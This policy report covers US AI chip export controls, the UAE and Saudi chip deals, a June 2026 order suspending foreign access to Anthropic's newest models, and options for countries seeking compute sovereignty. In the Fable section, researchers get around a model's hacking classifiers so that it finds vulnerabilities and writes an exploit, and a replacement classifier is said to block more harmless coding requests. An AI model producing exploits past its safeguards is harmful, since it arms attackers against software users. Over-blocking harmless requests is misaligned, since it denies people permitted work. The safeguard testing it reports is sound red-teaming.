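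Supporters of the rule included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* argued that computing power limited how widely companies could deploy AI as well as how fast they could develop it. On this view, controlling chips would still matter even if good open models were available. CNAS (2025) recommended keeping the rule's protections for model weights and something like its caps for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which it thought were rich enough to overtake the United States.

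### Abandoned in 2025, repealed in 2026

Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. That week, while President Trump was visiting the Gulf, the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". Commerce promised a replacement, but the old text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

In early 2026, the Commerce Department drafted a rule based on the size of each project. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that buyers of up to 1,000 GB300s would have received quick approval, while larger projects would have needed advance permission and inspections. Any organization with 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure and have its government negotiate with Washington. 200,000 of these chips have nearly 14 times the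 TPP that a national cap under the diffusion rule would have allowed. The department withdrew the draft in March.

The November 2026 rule finally removed the diffusion rule, which it said "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This ended the worldwide license requirement, the small-order exception, the program for approved data centers and the controls on model weights. WilmerHale points out that the new limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, 12 million TPP, is less than half the old small-order exception. But that exception was for buyers outside China and the other embargoed countries, most of whom now face no limit.

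According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the United States required licenses for chip exports to about 40 countries before November, and the new rule added five. An Indian or Polish company can therefore buy as many B300s as it can find and afford, as long as it has no Chinese parent and does not provide too much computing power to Chinese companies.

### How the UAE got its chips

The United States first required licenses for chip exports to the UAE in 2023 because officials feared China would gain access to the chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, got some chips after months of negotiations. In those negotiations, it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese companies, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. The diffusion rule was partly an attempt to avoid similar negotiations with every country.

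The Trump administration returned to negotiating. During Trump's visit in May 2025, work began on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025, the United States approved exports of up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent to each of the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to ServerNews. The licenses reportedly required each country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. At about $4 million per rack of 72, the full allotment of chips alone would cost each country about $1.9 billion.

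The UAE's 35,000 chips had about 2.4 times the total processing performance (TPP) that the diffusion rule's national cap allowed. But the rule could have allowed G42 even more, since an approved operator could hold the equivalent of 79,100 GB300s by the end of 2026.

The first chips arrived about a year after the visit. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the delivery on May 8 without saying how many chips were delivered, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He said the UAE was "doubling down" on American technology, not hedging or diversifying.

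The November approval depended on security assurances and a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of safeguards that the two governments jointly oversee, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). Public descriptions of these safeguards are much less specific than the diffusion rule's security standards, so it is hard to tell which are stricter.

On July 10, 2026, the United States removed the license requirement for the UAE government and approved companies, including G42 and its cloud business, Core42. The Commerce Department cited trade, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's help against Iran, particularly during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran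 war with expanded access* presents the change as a reward for that help. These reasons have little to do with whether chips in Abu Dhabi are safe from diversion, which had been the main question since 2023.

EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) explains that the exemption for G42 and Core42 runs until April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they will need BIS approval. The rule does not specify whether becoming American would require a new headquarters, a new parent company or new shareholders. The deadline and this ambiguity give Washington leverage over both companies, although the government can block only their future purchases, not the use of chips they already have.

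Other recipients in the UAE still need a license unless BIS has preapproved everyone in the transaction, according to Holland & Knight.

### Who runs the Gulf's data centers

American companies will run much of the UAE's new capacity. Eight of them, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon and xAI, can import chips for their own projects there without a license. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners in Stargate UAE, the best-known project. BIS also intends to "favorably review" applications from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund that has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

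The campus's first 200 megawatts could power roughly 96,000 GPUs, at the ratio SemiAnalysis uses for large rental contracts. The full 5 gigawatts, if completed, could power about 2.4 million, enough to run 138 million coding agents at once if the companies could get that many chips. Khaleej Times writes that American technology in Abu Dhabi could serve about half the world's population, which would mean one agent for every 30 of those people.

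The planned UAE campus would serve customers across much of Asia and Africa, and most foreign companies could use it without a license. Chinese companies are the main exception. The November rule limits how much computing power a foreign data center can give them, and WilmerHale notes that the limit also applies to foreign data centers run by American companies.

No standing rule now requires a license to store closed weights in Abu Dhabi. Under the diffusion rule, OpenAI could have kept controlled weights in a secure data center there if it or another allied company ran the site, while G42 would have faced a presumption of denial. The repeal of the weights control leaves these decisions largely to companies and the terms of individual agreements.

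The war with Iran has shown that data centers in the Gulf are vulnerable to attack, a risk that export licenses cannot remove. In March 2026, strikes hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati data center zones. A customer can restore model weights from a copy stored elsewhere, but replacing thousands of destroyed accelerators during a shortage would take much longer.

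Saudi Arabia got the same initial limit of 35,000 chips as the UAE, but the July exemption covered only the UAE. It is unclear how many of the chips had reached Saudi Arabia by late 2026. Both countries depend heavily on Nvidia. Five days before Jensen Huang's return, Hancock (2026) warned in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that the company's leadership crisis could complicate their plans.

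### Caps or individual deals

Under the diffusion rule, a government knew how many chips it could expect and what it had to do to get more. In a negotiated deal, officials can take account of a country's circumstances, such as its ties to China or its willingness to pay for data centers in the United States, but the outcome can also depend on a war or a president's priorities. ServerNews mentions concerns about conflicts of interest in the UAE's case. Such conflicts are easier to avoid when a published formula sets the limits.

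Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in May 2025 that officials would struggle to negotiate dozens of such deals. The UAE's experience partly supports this, since its first chips took a year to arrive. But the United States left most countries free to import chips without negotiating a deal, and concentrated on a few that it considered risky or especially useful.

They also predicted that smuggling would move from country to country if the United States restricted only the countries where it had most recently become a problem. The November rule then added license requirements for five such countries. A worldwide rule would have covered all of them from the start, but it would also have meant more paperwork for many countries where smuggling was never a serious problem.

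### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration has also tried to persuade countries to buy American AI. Its American AI Exports Program, which began in October 2025, promotes "full-stack" packages that combine hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The program follows a July 2025 executive order, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

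On April 1, 2026, the Commerce Department opened a 90-day call for proposals from groups of companies. Mondaq's *US Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* lists faster license reviews and priority access to federal credit among the benefits. Each group must have a US-based lead member, and officials presume that at least 51 percent of the hardware content will be American, according to PolicyRisk. The government can introduce the group to foreign officials, but it does not guarantee a license, a loan or a contract.

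The program could help most in countries that face no cap but cannot afford a large data center. A loan would let a buyer spread the cost of a $4 million rack over several years, and the package would include people who know how to run it. It would also encourage the buyer to choose an American model over Kimi or DeepSeek, whereas the diffusion rule did little to influence that choice. But the program does not reserve any chips for these countries, so their buyers will still compete with Microsoft, Google and G42 for supply.

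## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, and countries that rely on others

A country with no accelerators can still use the best American models over the internet, as long as the developers are allowed to sell to foreigners. In June 2026, Anthropic temporarily lost that permission for its two newest models. It could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, and most users waited until July 1 to get one of them back. A country that loses access to a closed model can run an open-weight one instead, but only if it has accelerators, and most countries have few or none.

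### Ninety minutes' notice

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, came with strict classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners that use it to defend software. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

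After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It used an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires a single company to get a license, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new rule. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's older models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

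In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI official. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to turn Fable into something like a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

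Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is right, the order denied British and Japanese users help that a Chinese company's model could also give them.

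The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, recounts that in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company sought limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Foreign customers therefore had little way to predict which models the government might restrict next.

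### What came back on July 1

On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable became available again worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, and on the major cloud platforms soon afterwards.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, rapid warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for official testing.

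Only a set of American organizations regained access to Mythos. Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting after the formal license requirement ended, because the company was still coordinating their access with the government. In August, the administration reportedly finalized a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Other governments therefore cannot read the terms that may determine when their citizens get the next model.

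### Is an answer an export?

The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

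It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when someone in Paris sends a prompt and gets an answer. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the user sees only text. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 statement that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could reply that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on the answers. But the regulations do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code.

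Rozenshtein also considers the theory that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. This theory fits the government's worry better. It would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require proof that Anthropic's filters did not work. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The November rule on rented chips raises a narrower version of the problem because it regulates hardware, while the June letter applied to the model itself.

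### How much the loss mattered

The order made no exception for allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries it covered. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports a warning from France's president that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. It adds that companies using the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic.

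Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Americans lost the models too, which supports this reading. The immediate damage was also limited, because Fable had been public for only three days and customers could return to Opus 4.8 or switch to a competitor. But the same kind of letter could withdraw a model that hospitals had used for a year, and the harm to customers would be the same whether or not the government was targeting them.

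A country that wants a substitute that no foreign government can switch off needs an open-weight model, and for some work these are clearly worse than closed models. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20 tasks. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from them than these scores suggest.

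Defenders need the same skills to find flaws before attackers do, so an open model is a weak replacement for Mythos, though a much better one for an ordinary assistant. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much defensive work, such as sorting logs or deciding which flaws to patch first, does not need a frontier model.

The supply of open models could also end. The best ones come from China, which could stop its companies from publishing new weights. There were also reports in July that the United States was considering limits on their use. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves. Storing them is cheap, because K3's 1.56 terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive.

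### Where the accelerators are

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) groups countries by the accelerators that large public clouds rent out there. Compute North countries have accelerators suited to training, Compute South countries have ones more useful for inference, and Compute Desert countries have none. According to Gomes, the study found that 39 countries had large public cloud regions and that 30 of those countries offered GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 of the 101 regions with GPUs.

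An Oxford update counted 132 cloud regions with accelerators in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these countries, 24 had chips for training and nine had only chips for inference. About 160 countries had no such regions and so fall in the "Compute Desert". Brazil was the only South American country with any, according to Digitpatrox's *So much for data sovereignty*. The update covers nine providers with about 70 percent of the market, according to the paper's abstract, so a country in the Compute Desert may still have a university cluster or a small local cloud.

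The names can be misleading, because running a very large model takes the same class of hardware as training one. Kimi K3 needs eight B300s or 32 H100s, and a Compute South country whose clouds offer only weaker chips may be unable to load it. The counts also give a region with a few hundred GPUs the same weight as one with 100,000. Measured by performance, compute is much more concentrated. Gomes cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for all other countries.

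### Foreign companies on home soil

Many of the data centers outside the United States belong to American companies or depend on them to operate. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, using public information up to late 2024. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided its cloud service, and used the size of the investment as a stand-in for computing power:

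| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies account for three-quarters of the investment in AI projects with a known operator (56 ÷ 75). The true share is uncertain because well-known American cloud companies are easier to identify than small local firms, and Richardson and colleagues think they undercounted Chinese operators. Still, American companies would account for more than half of all the AI investment even if they operated none of the unidentified projects.

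A government can give orders to its own companies abroad as well as regulate what happens on its territory. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee to keep data stored in France from American authorities, according to the newsletter *Sovereign Compute*.

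The CLOUD Act gives American authorities access to data but not the power to stop a service. Sanctions or another export order, however, could force an American operator to turn off a customer's model in Frankfurt, and German law might not be able to keep it running. A locally owned data center avoids this risk. It still uses American chips, but if the weights are on its own disks, it can keep running the model after a dispute begins. The United States could more easily block its next order of chips than stop it from using the ones it has.

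### Britain's chips and Kenya's options

Britain has strong AI researchers but no frontier laboratory of its own. (Google DeepMind is in London but belongs to Alphabet.) The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that its capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS in a year. Most of it is in Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. If the British figure counts an H100 at its advertised speed for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the number of H100 equivalents is:

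21,000,000 ÷ 3,958 ≈ 5,300

At the chip's ordinary speed, which is half as high, the count would be 10,600 chips. But Isambard-AI draws only about 5 megawatts, which would be 470 watts per chip, and a single H100 can use 700. The lower chip count is therefore more likely.

At 32 H100s per copy, 5,300 H100s could run 165 copies of Kimi K3. If each copy handled 48 coding sessions, as eight newer accelerators did in LMSYS's test, they could run about 7,900 agents at once. The benchmark that gave 1.4 agents per H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro gives a similar figure, 7,400. Running that many agents would take every public chip away from the scientists who use them now.

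Kenya, by contrast, is using its geothermal power to attract a data center campus with foreign partners. The campus will rely on foreign platforms and hardware, so it brings investment but would not necessarily give Kenya control of any chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic inference capacity for a government's sensitive work costs from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose Kenya spent $20 million, at the lower end of that range, on a public data center. If racks made up about two-thirds of the cost, as in Bernstein's estimate for a large site, it could buy three GB300 racks at $4 million each.

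The table compares this with Britain's current machines, with a £750 million supercomputer that Britain plans for 2030, and with one of the "gigafactories" the European Union wants to build. It assumes that about two-thirds of Britain's £750 million, or of roughly $1 billion, went on GB300 racks at today's price, as in the Kenyan example, and that the gigafactory also used these chips:

| Program | Accelerators | Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | People per agent |
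|---|---|---|---|
| British public compute now | 5,300 H100 equivalents | 7,400 | 9,300 |
| Britain, £750 million | 12,200 GB300s | 700,000 | 100 |
| Kenya, hypothetical $20 million | 216 GB300s | 12,400 | 4,600 |
| One EU gigafactory | 100,000 GB300s | 5.75 million | 80 |

Three new racks in Nairobi could therefore support more agents than all of Britain's public computers. The comparison is unfair to Isambard-AI because the H200 figure comes from a server that had little memory left after loading the model. A large linked machine should do better, but even if Isambard-AI did five times better, Britain would have only one agent for every 1,900 people. Britain bought the machine mainly for research. A government that wants a fallback for inference should buy a few of the newest racks and should not judge its capacity by exaFLOPS.

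A Kenyan center of this size would use about 450 kilowatts, so electricity would not be a serious obstacle. Finding engineers and getting the racks during a shortage would be harder. The center could keep ministries, hospitals and a national security team working if they lost access to foreign models, but not the whole economy.

### Build, share, sign or rent

**National compute.** The figures above cover only running a model. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars and a research staff that few countries have, and whoever succeeds has to spend again a year later. Woodward and Rogoyski think this is out of reach for nearly everyone. They also cite a CNAS index in which about 70 percent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. American technology companies now sell "sovereign" packages, but Stanford HAI's *The commercial landscape of AI sovereignty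 offerings* finds that these often change the form of a buyer's dependence without ending it. A buyer should ask who can log in to the machines, who holds the weights, and whether the service would keep running if the supplier had to leave.

**Shared regional facilities.** Several small countries can use an expensive machine better than one can, because one alone may not have enough simultaneous requests to make each token cheap. Distance hardly matters, since even 3,000 kilometers of fiber adds only about 30 milliseconds to an answer. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a modest pool of computing power lets countries leave a supplier that breaks its promises. But the host country controls the building and may serve its own ministries first in a crisis, so members need to agree on their shares before they buy the chips. Europe's planned gigafactories would also rely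 on imported accelerators and pay about twice as much for electricity as facilities in the United States.

**Guaranteed access.** A contract with Anthropic would have helped little in June, because the company had to obey the order. At best, it could have provided for notice, a refund or help with moving to another model. Only the American government can promise not to issue such an order. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for their defenders. The June 26 letter shows that officials can write exemptions. But a government can break its promise in an emergency, which is when the other country needs it most. Europe built its own satellite navigation system partly because the United States, its longtime ally, could deny it GPS.

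Renting an open model from a company abroad is the cheapest option, since the customer pays only for what it uses. It also gives more protection than renting a closed model, because a customer that loses one host can use the same weights at another, provided the hosts are not all subject to the same government. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries map their dependencies and spread them among several suppliers. The Georgetown research center CSET says that a country behind the frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from controlling it.

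For most small and poor countries, it makes sense to rent for everyday use from hosts in at least two jurisdictions, store the weights of a good open model, and share a few racks with neighbors for essential services. The racks have to be in place before they are needed, because some of the memory takes a year or more to arrive. Staff should also practice switching to the open model, since software that works with Fable may fail with Kimi. A richer country such as Britain can afford its own racks but still has reason to negotiate for access to models like Mythos, because no open model can replace them.

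### Do restrictions push users to less supervised models?

Gomes argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users switch to models that nobody monitors. Anthropic can block a request to Fable, keep the data for 30 days and close an abusive account, but it can do none of this when someone runs Kimi on a private server. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* argues that the ban made open models more commercially attractive because no country can suddenly forbid their use. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI.

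The evidence for this is still indirect. Gomes relies on evidence of chip smuggling and on a survey in which 69 percent of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people get around bans, but they don't show that many customers left Anthropic for Kimi in June. Most could go back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic also supervises. A longer ban on all American models would test the argument much better.

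Supporters of restriction can also reply that moving to an unsupervised model does less harm if that model is weaker. A criminal who gives up Mythos for Kimi K3 loses a tool that can write exploits K3 can't, and defenders gain time to fix the flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly argue that even if controls eventually fail, a delay of months matters while models are improving quickly. But the delay hurts allied defenders if they lose the stronger model too.

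The case for a restriction therefore depends on whether open models can already do what the government fears. They could not manage the hardest exploits in the July tests, which is a reason to limit Mythos to trusted users, including allies. But Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 did just as well on the flaws in Amazon's report. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a standard way to assess such reports, and for remedies in proportion to the danger. The government could have asked for the new classifier while leaving Fable online, provided that Anthropic agreed to build it. The two sides still dispute whether Anthropic refused.
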